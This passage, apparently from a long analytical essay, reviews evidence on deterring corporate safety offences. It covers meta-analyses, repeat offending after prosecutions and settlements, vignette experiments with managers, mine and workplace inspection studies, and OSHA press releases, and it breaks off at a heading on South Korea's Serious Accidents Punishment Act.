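Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, reanalysed the evidence using 80 effect sizes from 58 studies and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, and it did not do so in every type of study. Combinations of measures significantly and consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. They recommended regular inspections with some cooperation or education for the industry, and thought a mixture of interventions would probably have the biggest impact.

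The evidence for mixtures of enforcement is weaker than it appears. The 2014 review classed a study as "multiple treatments" if it combined several kinds of enforcement into one score, such as by adding together people's survey answers about the likelihood of prosecution and the likelihood of an inspection. Such a score does not test whether an agency gets better results by using both. A score built from several answers also tends to contain less random error than a single answer, which can by itself raise a correlation. The company-level figure for multiple treatments, 0.114, is only slightly higher than the 0.083 for punitive sanctions. Only one of the two is statistically significant, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

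In a commentary in the same issue, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, Braithwaite (2016) called the reanalysis credible within the limits of its data. He highlighted inspections and the value of having a range of penalties and remedies. The finding favours a theory he helped to develop, responsive regulation, in which regulators start with persuasion and move to harsher measures if a company does not respond. He acknowledged that the research had yet to establish which mixture works or how to combine punishment with persuasion.

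Schell-Busey and colleagues wanted more consistent measures of corporate crime. Braithwaite disagreed about what to measure, replying that governments care more about death, disease and injury than about compliance with safety law for its own sake, and that criminologists studying companies could reasonably focus on saving lives from hazardous products. This seems right for product safety, because a company can obey every rule and still sell something lethal. Measuring harm would also avoid some of the trouble with inspections, since a second inspection adds violations to the record without adding deaths.

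Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018), in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, revisited the same project and warned that its method assumes the studies measure the same thing, which studies of corporate crime may not do. When the 2014 review split its company-level correlations for regulatory policy by offence, stricter policy was associated with significantly less financial crime and significantly more environmental crime, so the average of −0.061 describes neither relationship. Faulty brakes may differ from fraud as much as chemical leaks do, so even a precise average for corporate crime would be an unreliable guide to safety failures in products.

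The research organisation 3ie, which maps evidence reviews, has high confidence in the more cautious analysis, by Simpson and colleagues, and low confidence in the one by Schell-Busey and colleagues. In a 2021 handbook chapter that relied heavily on the pooled results, Simpson and colleagues were more pessimistic than in either analysis. They concluded that passing new laws was ineffective, that criminal sanctions such as arrest and prison worked inconsistently, and that fines seemed to work only in the short term and only when very high.

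In *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) planned an update that would add studies published from 2012 to 2018. They hoped to report by August 2021, but no finished update appears to have followed. The best pooled estimates therefore still rest on research from before 2012.

### Companies that offend again

Other studies test specific deterrence by following companies after a punishment and counting how many offend again. The results look discouraging at first. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, describe a study of 477 large American manufacturers in 1975 and 1976 that found high levels of repeat offending, with oil, car and drug companies among the worst. The more recent studies that Kluin and colleagues reviewed show many companies offending occasionally and a small group offending often. But only two of the 33 studies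 list product safety or product liability among the offences they cover, and both mix it with other offences such as price-fixing.

The most detailed American figures are in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*. They cover publicly traded companies that federal prosecutors pursued between 2001 and 2018, including those that settled. The researchers merged cases about the same misconduct and found that 51 of the 272 companies, or 19 percent, had faced more than one case. This probably understates repeat offending, because a company that first faced a case in 2017 had only a year to face another.

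Repeat offenders paid an average penalty of $256 million, compared with $122 million for companies with a single case. As a share of the company's market value, however, their average penalty was much smaller, at 0.42 percent compared with 19.67 percent. A few tiny companies with fines that were very large relative to their value may have pulled up the second average, but the gap is very large. The article's explanation is that large companies can treat their fines as a cost of doing business. That would fit the 2021 finding that only very high fines work.

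It could also arise because large companies have more chances to offend. Suppose every factory has a 1 percent chance each year of an offence that leads to prosecution. Over the ten years after a first case, a company with two factories has an 18 percent chance of facing another, and a company with 40 factories has a 98 percent chance. If the first prosecution halved the risk at each of the 40 factories but had no effect on the smaller company, the large company would still have an 87 percent chance of reoffending. It would wrongly appear to have been deterred less than the smaller one.

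The article acknowledges this possibility, and adds that prosecutors may prefer famous defendants. Counting offences per employee or per factory would help account for company size. Larger companies offend more in many of the studies that Kluin and colleagues reviewed, but not in all, and in at least one study the pattern depended on whether the researchers counted violations or calculated a rate. Comparisons by age can mislead in a similar way. In one of the two studies that included product safety or liability, older companies had more years with an offence, but younger companies were at greater risk once the researchers accounted for other differences.

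The rise in reports and complaints during the 2010s, which the article treats as a sign of more corporate crime, is weak evidence about whether products became more dangerous. The article's three sources, which include whistleblowers' tips to the American financial markets regulator, all concern finance or companies' disclosures to investors. Even if misconduct did rise, we can't tell whether the larger fines and fewer prosecutions of those years caused it, because there is no unaffected group to compare with.

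### Reoffending after settlements

In *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Claypool (2019) found 38 companies that faced another federal criminal case after signing a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement. Of these, 24 received at least one further agreement, and 25 pleaded guilty to later crimes. Half of the 38 were banks or other financial companies, and some of the others made drugs or medical devices. Claypool concludes that the agreements do not prevent reoffending.

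The agreements clearly do not always prevent reoffending, but the figures are less damning than the list of names. The 38 companies accounted for 78 of the 535 agreements that prosecutors had signed since 1992. If each of the other 457 agreements was with a different company, about 8 percent of the companies that signed one had reoffended by 2019. Whether that is high depends on how often companies of similar size reoffend after a conviction, since 36 of the 38 had appeared on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. A company may also have signed its second agreement over something unrelated to the first, for example if a bank stopped laundering money but still helped its clients evade tax.

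Claypool's case is stronger on how prosecutors responded to breaches. An agreement is supposed to deter because the company will face the original charges if it breaks the terms. Twelve of the 38 companies faced new criminal enforcement before their agreement expired, and another nine did within 18 months of its end. Yet Claypool found that prosecutors had penalized a breach only seven times in 535 agreements, extending the agreement in four cases and prosecuting in three. A company that knew this record had little reason to fear the original charges. The reoffending may therefore reflect how rarely prosecutors enforced the agreements more than what an agreement could achieve if enforced.

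### Punishment by investors and customers

A company can also lose money because investors and customers turn against it, and those losses may be larger than the fine. Researchers can estimate them from changes in share price, although it is easy to measure the change on the wrong day. According to *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, a company's shares generally fall when prosecutors file charges, recover quickly, and tend to rise when the fine is announced. The article suggests that shareholders therefore have little reason to demand reform.

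However, a company's value can rise on the day it is fined even though the fine is a real loss, because investors may have expected a larger one. Suppose a carmaker's defect becomes public and investors expect $2 billion in legal penalties and $3 billion in lost profits from customers who go elsewhere. The company's value falls by $5 billion. Two years later it settles for $1.5 billion, and its value rises by $500 million. Since the defect became public, the company has lost $4.5 billion in value, a third of it from the legal penalty.

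If customers usually account for a large share of that loss, tougher penalties add less to deterrence than they seem to, because the carmaker already has a strong reason to avoid a scandal. But customers can only react to defects they know about, so the risk of losing them also gives a company a reason to hide defects. Customers are also likely to react more strongly to a car that kills its driver than to one that kills pedestrians, so deterrence depends more on legal penalties when the victims are not the buyers.

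## Experiments on criminal and civil threats

Records of corporate crime rarely show whether a threat of punishment changed anyone's mind. A vignette experiment tests this more directly. Participants read a short story, typically about a manager who breaks a rule, and say how likely they would be to do the same. The researchers randomly vary details of the story, such as whether the company is thriving or struggling. Because participants are assigned to versions at random, a difference between the two groups' answers is probably due to the company's finances.

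This reasoning applies only to the details that researchers randomize. Many studies of managers instead ask participants how likely and how bad they think punishment would be, then compare the more fearful participants with the rest. Those comparisons are no better than an ordinary survey. The difference matters because the 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues found less deterrence in experiments than in other designs.

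### Lawsuits and criminal fines

Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, asked more than 700 first-year law students how likely they would be to do various risky things, such as lending house guests a boat without life jackets. The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group read that there would be no legal consequences, another that they might face a significant criminal fine, and a third that they might be sued and have to pay for any injury. The fourth group's survey did not describe the law.

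The threat of criminal punishment had a large and statistically significant effect on what students said they would do. Students threatened with a lawsuit were about as willing to take the risks as those who faced no liability, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This seems to contradict Khanna's view that civil liability can do nearly everything criminal liability does. But the two threats differed in more than their legal label. A student would owe damages only if somebody got hurt, whereas the fine may have seemed to apply to anyone caught taking the risk. Students who were confident that nobody would drown had little reason to fear a lawsuit. The students were also given no probabilities, so they may have imagined a more likely or larger loss in the criminal version.

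John Goldberg, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, objected to the wording of the lawsuit version. Students in that group read that there were "no laws or rules against" the activities, only a risk of having to pay. They could have taken this to mean that they were allowed to be careless if they paid, although negligence law forbids carelessness. If so, the experiment partly measured the effect of calling conduct illegal. A civil penalty for breaking a safety rule would also mark the conduct as illegal, but the experiment did not test one.

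*Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) examined existing reviews of research on real lawsuits. It found no conclusive evidence either way on whether they deter harmful conduct, except in the case of company directors' liability to shareholders. Eight of the studies it describes looked at laws that capped the damages patients could win for non-financial losses. None found that medical care got worse, and two found fewer deaths or complications. The only review it discusses that covers defective products dates from 1992.

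In *Fines versus Damages*, Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2023) had participants invest in preventing accidents, and kept the payment after an accident the same whether it was a fine or compensation. Becker's formula predicts no difference, but people invested less in prevention under fines when the money went to prosocial ends, perhaps because an accident seems less bad if it pays for something useful. That is the opposite of what the students' answers would suggest, but the experiment concerned who receives the money and has little bearing on the stigma of a conviction.

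### What managers expect to lose

Law students' choices about lending a boat are weak evidence of how managers would run a factory. In *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013) recruited 161 people, most of them experienced managers. Seventy worked for a steel company or a paper company, and the other 91 came from a marketing list of people who make environmental decisions. The participants read stories in which a manager ignored an order from the US Environmental Protection Agency or released toxins into a waterway. In 70 percent of their 237 answers, they said there was no chance they would do the same.

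Participants also rated how likely and how serious an arrest or a personal lawsuit would be, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score for legal threat. A second score covered informal punishment, such as losing a job or the respect of business associates, if the company found out but the authorities did not. With other factors held constant, a one-unit increase in the legal score went with 43 percent lower odds of being willing to break the rule. A one-unit increase in the informal score, which had a range of about 3.6 units, went with 51 percent lower odds. In a group where 30 percent were willing to break the rule, those reductions would lower the share to about 20 percent and 17 percent, respectively.

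Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they thought the violation would help their career, and each extra point was associated with 22 percent higher odds that they would commit it. A three-point increase was therefore enough to cancel the effect of a one-unit increase in legal threat. This fits Steinbuch's account of managers who profit personally from a risk that others bear.

However, Simpson and colleagues did not randomize these threats, so respect for the law or concern for rivers, rather than fear of arrest, may explain the link. They did randomize details about the company, but none had a significant effect in the full analysis. For example, whether the company had fired earlier violators or ignored them did not clearly matter. With only 237 answers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but its evidence for deterrence comes from the part of the design that was not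 randomized, which is weaker.

Legal threats significantly reduced willingness among employees of the two manufacturers, while informal threats did so among people from the marketing list, whose organizations had about 14 employees on average. Carmakers and aircraft makers are more like the steel company than a firm of 14 people, so the overall result may understate how much legal threats matter to them. But the result for manufacturers comes from 70 people at two companies, and most of the 48 companies the researchers approached did not agree to take part.

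### Punishing the manager or the company

Managers seem to fear their own punishment more than their employer's, though they think their own is less likely. Smith, Simpson and Huang (2007), in *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing*, gave 78 managers and business students three stories, about price-fixing, bribery and illegal emissions. The table shows their average ratings on scales from 0 to 10, where 10 means certainty for likelihood and "a very big problem" for severity.

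| Consequence | Likelihood for the person | Likelihood for the company | Severity for the person | Severity for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | 3.88 | 4.65 | 9.48 | 8.42 |
| Civil lawsuit | 3.56 | 5.05 | 9.35 | 8.26 |
| Investigation by a regulator | 4.58 | 5.59 | Not available | 7.85 |

Participants rated a personal lawsuit as almost as bad as an arrest, which counts against the view that criminal law is especially frightening to managers. But the rating scale stopped at 10, so it could not measure how much worse prison would be. Participants also put their own chance of arrest at nearly 40 percent, probably far above the real risk. If so, some of the deterrence in these studies depends on an overestimate that experienced offenders might not make.

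Simpson and colleagues tried to compare threats to the manager with threats to the company in their environmental study. People who expected severe punishment for one also tended to expect it for the other, so neither score was significant when the researchers analysed them together. Analysed separately, threats to the manager had the stronger and more consistent relationship with willingness to offend. This gives some support to Steinbuch and Steinzor, who want executives to face prison. A better test would randomly assign managers to be told either that they would be liable or that only their company would be. None of these studies did this.

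Reviews have found similar results. According to the 2021 handbook chapter on deterring corporate crime, regulatory sanctions seem to deter individuals but have "wildly inconsistent" effects on companies. Part of this difference may come from how researchers measure offending, because surveys of individuals often record what people intend to do, while a company's record depends on what inspectors find.

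### Disapproval and moral belief

Legal threats may work mainly by changing what people think is wrong or what they expect others to think of them. Smith and colleagues estimated that a one standard deviation increase in perceived legal threat was associated with a 0.27 standard deviation drop in willingness to offend. All of that drop came through participants' moral judgments and the informal consequences they expected. With those held constant, people who perceived more legal threat were slightly more willing to offend.

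The analysis assumes that legal threats shape moral judgments, but people may instead expect the state to punish bribery because they already think it is wrong. In that case, making the law harsher would have less effect than the estimate implies.

In an earlier experiment by Paternoster and Simpson (1996), which Smith and colleagues describe, legal threats reduced willingness to offend only among people with below-average moral commitment. A weak average effect could therefore hide a strong effect on the few managers who would otherwise break the law. Those managers matter most for safety, although the ones who conceal a defect may believe they are doing nothing wrong.

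Smith and colleagues randomized whether a supervisor had ordered the violation, and participants were more willing to commit it when a supervisor had ordered it. Punishing senior managers could therefore prevent offences by their subordinates too. The environmental study found a difference in the same direction, but the difference was not significant in the full analysis.

Smith and colleagues suggest that governments would achieve more by making punishment more certain than by lengthening sentences, because participants already rated the severity of personal punishment at more than 9 out of 10. That is plausible for managers like these, though some other experiments have found that severity deters more than certainty.

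### Perceived threats and actual compliance

Researchers can compare managers' fears with their companies' records instead of relying on stated intentions. Braithwaite and Makkai did this in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), using interviews with 410 chief executives of Australian nursing homes. They compared what the executives expected to happen if they broke the rules with how well the homes met quality standards, according to both the executives and official records.

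Braithwaite and Makkai, who studied nursing homes, called the deterrence model "a stark failure". Executives who thought inspectors would detect violations complied somewhat better, but only on some measures. The perceived likelihood and severity of punishment after detection did not predict compliance. Threats worked no better on owners than on hired managers, and no better in for-profit homes than in others. These results are hard to reconcile with the theory that the main obstacle to deterrence is that managers' interests differ from shareholders'.

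That verdict may be too harsh. An executive whose home has just failed an inspection has good reason to think that inspectors catch violations, so poor compliance can raise the perceived risk and hide a deterrent effect. Following the homes over time helps with this problem. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, did so with data from 1988 to 1990 and again found partial support for a deterrent effect from the certainty of detection. According to Smith and colleagues, the effect appeared only among managers who scored low on a measure of emotionality.

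The nursing-home studies provide little evidence about the threat of prison because the regulator could impose only a narrow range of sanctions. Inspectors can also see many of a nursing home's failings in a single visit, unlike a carmaker's. But the studies measured what organizations did, so they deserve more weight than questionnaire answers in judging whether executives respond to ordinary regulatory penalties.

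### From a questionnaire to a company

Vignette experiments can show that a threat people have noticed changes what they say they would do. The researchers drew participants' attention to the threat by describing the law or asking about arrest directly. A manager with a launch date to meet may never think about the law, and Smith and colleagues note that managers often don't know it. None of these studies asked practising engineers whether they would report a dangerous defect.

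Stated intentions have some connection with behaviour. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by Pogarsky (2004) in which people's answers about hypothetical offences closely matched whether they actually cheated. But cheating in an experiment is a quick, private decision, whereas hiding a defect can require several people to stay silent for years.

Groups may respond to liability quite differently from individuals. *Incentivized Torts* (Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard, 2021) reports laboratory experiments on more than 200 people in groups of five. Four members of each group chose between a harmless option and a more profitable one that would wipe out the fifth member's earnings. Under one rule, those who chose the harmful option had to split the cost of compensating the victim equally.

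In one example, the harmless option pays each person $24, and the harmful one pays $35 but costs the victim $24. Someone who does harm alone keeps $11 after compensating the victim. Two people who split the compensation keep $23 each, still less than the harmless option pays, but three keep $27 each. In one version of the experiment, very few participants were willing to do harm alone or with one other person, but 92 percent were willing if two others joined in. Most chose the harmful option even when they did not know what the others would do.

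The participants could not talk to each other, so the experiment does not model a committee. The outcome is also not necessarily a failure of deterrence in Becker's terms, because the three people in the example gain more in total than the victim loses. But a fine on a company is spread even more thinly, across all the shareholders, whereas a person's prison sentence is not reduced because colleagues are also sentenced.

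## Larger fines compared with more inspections in mines and workplaces

In 2007 the US government sharply increased fines for safety violations in mines and, about six months later, began inspecting mines more often. Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*, used the delay between the two changes to compare their effects. The study covers only civil penalties and measures actual accidents rather than what managers say they would do.

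### Fines first, then inspections

The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) must inspect every underground mine four times a year and every surface mine twice. Inspectors who find a violation issue a citation, which carries a fine and a deadline for fixing the problem. Larger fines took effect in April 2007. In an example the government published with the new rules, the average fine at a coal mine owned by Peabody, a large mining company, would rise from $68 to $586.

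MSHA had been falling short of its required inspections. In October 2007 it announced the 100 Percent Plan to complete all of them. It moved inspectors to where they were most needed, and staff worked nearly 190,000 hours of overtime in fiscal year 2008.

Gmeiner and Gmeiner tracked accidents at each mine in every quarter from 2004 to 2009. They found that accidents did not clearly change after fines rose, but began to decline after the 100 Percent Plan. To separate the plan's effect from national causes such as better equipment, they also compared mines whose local MSHA office had increased inspections by more than the median amount with all other mines. The table compares averages per mine per quarter in April to December 2007 with those in 2008 and 2009.

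| Mines | Regular inspections | Accidents | Change in accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, larger increase in inspections | 0.343 to 0.483 | 0.348 to 0.318 | −9 percent |
| Surface, others | 0.449 to 0.451 | 0.235 to 0.220 | −6 percent |
| Underground, larger increase in inspections | 0.881 to 0.977 | 2.729 to 2.492 | −9 percent |
| Underground, others | 1.006 to 0.967 | 1.652 to 1.455 | −12 percent |

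Gmeiner and Gmeiner estimate that, in the first group, the plan reduced accidents by 42 percent at surface mines, where inspections had risen by 41 percent, and by 22 percent at underground mines, where inspections had risen by 11 percent. These estimates are much larger than the falls in the table, mainly because they measure a change of trend. At surface mines in the first group, accidents had been roughly flat since 2004. After the plan, the quarterly average fell by about 0.073 a year. Over two years that is 0.146, or 42 percent of the pre-plan average of 0.348. At surface mines in the second group, accidents were already falling before 2007 and kept falling at about the same rate, so Gmeiner and Gmeiner attribute none of that decline to the plan.

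The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The 42 percent is the estimated effect at the end of two years, so the average effect over those years would be about half as large. Even that average is more than twice the raw fall, although the estimate also adjusts for each mine's workforce and recent inspections. The estimate also assumes that accidents in each group would have continued on their earlier trend. But surface mines improved more than twice as fast where offices made the largest increases in inspections as where they made moderately large ones, as we would expect if inspections were responsible.

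Recorded violations at surface mines in the first group rose from 1.9 to 2.6 per quarter over the same period, so researchers who counted violations might have concluded that the plan made mines more dangerous.

Two other events could explain the fall in accidents. In June 2006 Congress passed the MINER Act, which led to the higher fines and required mine operators to prepare emergency plans. Most of the act concerned what happens after an accident, and accident rates did not change when it passed. Then in August 2007 a disaster at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah killed six miners and three rescuers, which may have frightened other operators into taking more care. Gmeiner and Gmeiner argue that a national scare should have affected both groups.

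A regional scare is harder to rule out, because most surface mines in Utah and several other western states were in the first group. But the decline was steeper, at 0.101 a year, when the analysis included only states with surface mines in both groups, which left out Utah.

### Did the larger fines fail?

The evidence that fines did nothing is weaker than the evidence that inspections worked, because it covers only three quarters. In that time, accidents at surface mines in the first group fell by 0.088 a year relative to their earlier trend, faster than the decline that Gmeiner and Gmeiner credit to inspections. At the other surface mines, they rose by 0.085 a year. Neither figure is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Their average is almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.07, so the data can't quite rule out an effect as large as that of inspections.

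Mines may also have needed more than nine months to respond. Gmeiner and Gmeiner assume that mines responded at once, since the government had proposed the increase in September 2006 and they had time to prepare. A delayed response to fines should have reduced accidents in both groups after October 2007, but the second group showed no such change. Mines in the first group started with more accidents, so they may have had more room to improve, but Gmeiner and Gmeiner found no improvement even among the more accident-prone mines in the second group.

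The study's main caveat is that MSHA increased inspections after fines had already gone up, so nobody observed what more inspections would have achieved with the old fines. The larger fines may have had no effect alone but still made each later inspection more of a threat, so the study does not show that fines are useless.

Average penalties per mine more than tripled, while inspections at surface mines in the first group rose by about 40 percent. Under Becker's model, in which companies care only about the expected penalty, the larger fines should have had more effect than the added inspections, although both changes may have been too small to matter. Suppose a mine would have to spend $10,000 to remove a hazard, and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding it. Raising the fine from $68 to $586 increases the expected penalty from $34 to $293, and also raising the chance of detection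 to 70 percent increases it to only $410. In both cases, the mine would still save money by leaving the hazard in place.

If mines responded to inspections anyway, they probably did so for some reason other than the fine. More than half of citations gave the mine a day or less to fix the problem. If it missed the deadline, an inspector could order it to stop using dangerous equipment or leave a dangerous area. Extra inspections may therefore have prevented accidents by removing hazards, without deterring anyone. Gmeiner and Gmeiner accept that this could explain part of their result. They also found that accidents were more closely related to the inspections mines received than to the increase mines should have expected from the plan. This fits the same explanation, but mines may also have doubted the plan until inspectors arrived.

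Very large fines may work better. Li (2020), whose research Gmeiner and Gmeiner discuss, found that coal mines did become safer in response to the 2007 increase. Li looked only at "flagrant" violations, which can cost a mine hundreds of thousands of dollars. These violations are very rare, and the typical fine remains small. MSHA's *By the Numbers FY 1978-2025* lists 87,372 citations and orders and $62.4 million in penalties for fiscal 2025, or about $714 per citation or order.

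Mines can also contest their fines before a review commission. *Mine Safety Penalty Structure and Enforcement Mechanisms of the Mine Act* (2014) discusses the aftermath of the Upper Big Branch mine explosion, which also led to prosecutions. It warns that higher penalties will have little effect if the commission cuts them back to their old levels.

A government audit in 2019 also found no link between fines and mine safety, but its method was poor. According to NPR (2019), the auditors used raw counts of serious accidents and violations instead of the regulator's usual safety measure, and analysed whole companies instead of individual mines. A company's raw totals partly reflect how many mines it owns.

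Some research finds that inspections also achieve little. In *Data Mining Mining Data*, Kniesner and Leeth ran more than 200 versions of their analysis on government data about underground coal mines and concluded that regulation had essentially no effect on safety. Gmeiner and Gmeiner argue that such studies measure how a mine behaves after an inspection, whereas theirs measures how it responds to the threat of more inspections. The distinction is fair, but less reassuring if their own result partly reflects inspectors removing hazards.

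### Inspecting workplaces at random

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates most other American workplaces. It has jurisdiction over about 8 million of them and can visit fewer than 1 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Inspectors often go where there has just been an accident or a complaint, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit them with improvements that were due to chance.

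Between 1996 and 2006, California's state regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent, which suggests that inspections prevented some of the more serious injuries. The improvement lasted at least five years. Inspected firms were no more likely to close, and the study found no clear effect on jobs, pay or sales.

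The study measured injuries with insurance claims because inspections can change how many injuries employers record, as Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress. Most earlier studies used the injury logs that employers keep for OSHA. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, so an inspection can appear to increase injuries when it only improved the records. After OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled.

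The Department of Labor's review of the study rated its evidence moderate, although Levine described it as a randomized trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its random sample, so they had to find similar firms themselves. Inspectors could also skip some of the selected firms, and a few of those could have ended up in the comparison group. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, so these problems probably did not create the result, but they make its size less certain.

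The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates to inspect between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the study, reports that workplaces selected by the lottery had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over the inspection year and the next three years. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

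That 3 percent understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA visited only about 80 percent of the selected workplaces and also visited 24 percent of the others within three years. Dividing 3 percent by the 56-point difference between those rates gives a crude estimate of about 5 percent per inspection. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger effect for the same programme, with 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. It also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing better which workplaces to inspect.

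A reduction of roughly 5 to 10 percent is much smaller than the one Gmeiner and Gmeiner report for mines, but it is still a good return for OSHA. Each inspection costs the agency about $3,400. Even on Arnold Ventures' cautious figure of 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection, OSHA spends about $4,250 for each serious injury prevented. None of these estimates include any deterrent effect on employers that OSHA did not inspect.

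### Publicizing violations

Matthew Johnson, who worked on both inspection studies, found strong evidence of general deterrence in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), a study of press releases. In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release when it penalized a workplace above a cutoff, which was about $40,000 in most regions. An employer facing a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one facing $39,000, but is more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson used this cutoff to measure how the publicity affected other companies.

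After OSHA issued a press release about a workplace, later inspections found 73 percent fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles, according to the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's research (2020). Workers at those nearby workplaces also suffered fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. In slides about the research, Johnson (2022) reports improvements up to 50 kilometres away.

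The exact size of these effects is uncertain. Crossing the cutoff made a press release more likely but did not guarantee one, so Johnson had to scale up the difference between the two sides, which also scaled up the error. The design is otherwise convincing. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, use the same cutoff and note that the policy did not come with new rewards or protections for whistleblowers that might also have affected the results.

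Penalties just above and just below the cutoff were almost equal, so the size of the fine cannot explain the difference. Neighbouring employers may have responded because they learned that OSHA issues fines, or because they feared appearing in the newspaper themselves. The second explanation has more support, because the response depended on how far workers could act on the news. Compliance improved where unions were strong but, according to the American Economic Association's summary, not where they were weak. Effects were also larger in areas with robust local newspapers.

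### Do inspections need penalties?

*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) screened 11,947 citations and kept 43 studies. It found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that inspections without penalties do not, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries*. If inspections worked mainly by removing hazards, they should reduce injuries even without a fine. The institute's president concluded that specific deterrence is much more effective than general deterrence.

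That conclusion goes too far. Inspectors usually penalize employers when they find something wrong, so penalized workplaces often had a hazard to remove. Suppose inspectors visit two factories and find an unguarded saw in one and nothing in the other. They fine the first factory, which fits a guard, and injuries there fall. Injuries at the second stay the same because it had no hazard to fix. The fine would appear to have worked even if the factory would have fitted the guard had the inspectors only asked. A better test would take many factories with similar violations and randomly choose which to fine.

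Comparing inspected workplaces is also a poor way to measure general deterrence, which Johnson's study measured more directly. An earlier review summarized by the Institute for Work & Health found limited to mixed evidence that the threat of inspections and penalties reduces injuries. Johnson's results strengthen the case that such threats can work if employers hear about them.

*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026), the newest review, pooled twelve studies and found a 25 percent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with a confidence interval from 3 to 43 percent. The studies' results varied so much that the average means little. The two newest studies, one of which was the federal lottery study, found a reduction of 11 percent, which is close to the results from random inspections. According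 to Public Health Law Research, a 2013 review found that enforcement reduced injuries in the long term but not the short term, and rated the evidence as low or very low quality.

Schubert and colleagues also report that high penalties made enforcement more effective while low ones did not, which fits the contrast between the flagrant violations Li studied and the small fines at most mines. However, they describe American research in which inspections and advisory visits were associated with fewer deaths, but higher average penalties were not.

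Results also differ among recent studies of inspections in particular industries. In Canadian research by McLeod and colleagues (2024), summarized by Schubert and colleagues, injury claims fell in the second year among transport companies inspected more than once. Claims rose in the first year among construction companies and did not change in manufacturing. In a 2024 randomized trial of Norwegian home-care services, inspections had no significant effect on sick leave. Sick leave may be a poor measure, because back and joint problems can take years to develop.

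*Building Safer Sites* (2025) found that construction sites were 17.3 percent less likely to have another incident after an inspection that followed a complaint than after other inspections. The researchers matched the sites on features such as firm size and past violations. But workers who are willing to complain may also be quicker to report hazards to their managers, which could make a site safer regardless of the inspection.

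Companies with several sites can respond in ways that a study of one site would miss. Raghunandan and Ruchti (2024) found that companies caught breaking safety rules in one US state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. They attribute this to regulators not sharing information. A company that expects each state to treat it as a first offender has less reason to improve safety in all of them.

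In 2025 the Trump administration cut OSHA fines for small businesses and others and planned to reduce inspections, according to Inside Climate News' *OSHA Just Reduced the Value of a Worker’s Life*. These changes may soon provide more evidence on the effects of fines and inspections, but if injuries rise after both, it will be hard to tell which was responsible.

### From civil penalties to prosecution

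For ordinary regulatory fines, the studies suggest that a higher chance of being penalized deters companies more than a larger penalty does. But raising these fines from tens to hundreds of dollars still leaves them trivial for a large company. The studies provide little evidence about the far larger sums at stake in a corporate prosecution, and none about prison.

These studies do show a disadvantage of relying on prosecution. MSHA can fine a mine as soon as an inspector finds a violation, whereas a criminal case requires more proof and usually takes much longer. If a government paid for prosecutors by employing fewer inspectors, punishment would probably become less certain and more hazards would remain. A government that kept its inspectors and added prosecutions for the worst cases would avoid this problem, but none of the studies tested that combination.

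Prosecutions also attract publicity, and Johnson's results suggest that publicity can change the behaviour of companies not involved in the case. But the press releases in that study concerned civil penalties of about $40,000, so a regulator can get this benefit without a conviction. The effect may also depend on unions at nearby workplaces pressing employers to improve safety, and for a car or a medicine that pressure would have to come from buyers.

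The results on inspections are harder to apply to engineered products, because a factory visit rarely reveals a hidden defect. Detecting a carmaker's defects more reliably would require independent testing, or analysts with access to crash reports and warranty claims. Most of the injuries in these studies were also much more common and less serious than the failures that lead to prosecutions. Only about 1 in 200 accidents in the mine data killed anyone, so a policy that prevents many falls and sprains could have a different effect on rare disasters.

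## Criminal laws on workplace deaths in South Korea, Britain and Australia

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act (SAPA) comes closest to a direct test of whether the threat of prison improves safety, because it makes chief executives criminally liable for deaths and at first applied only to larger workplaces. Britain and Australia have also created new crimes for fatal accidents, though Britain's applies only to organizations.

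### What the Korean law requires

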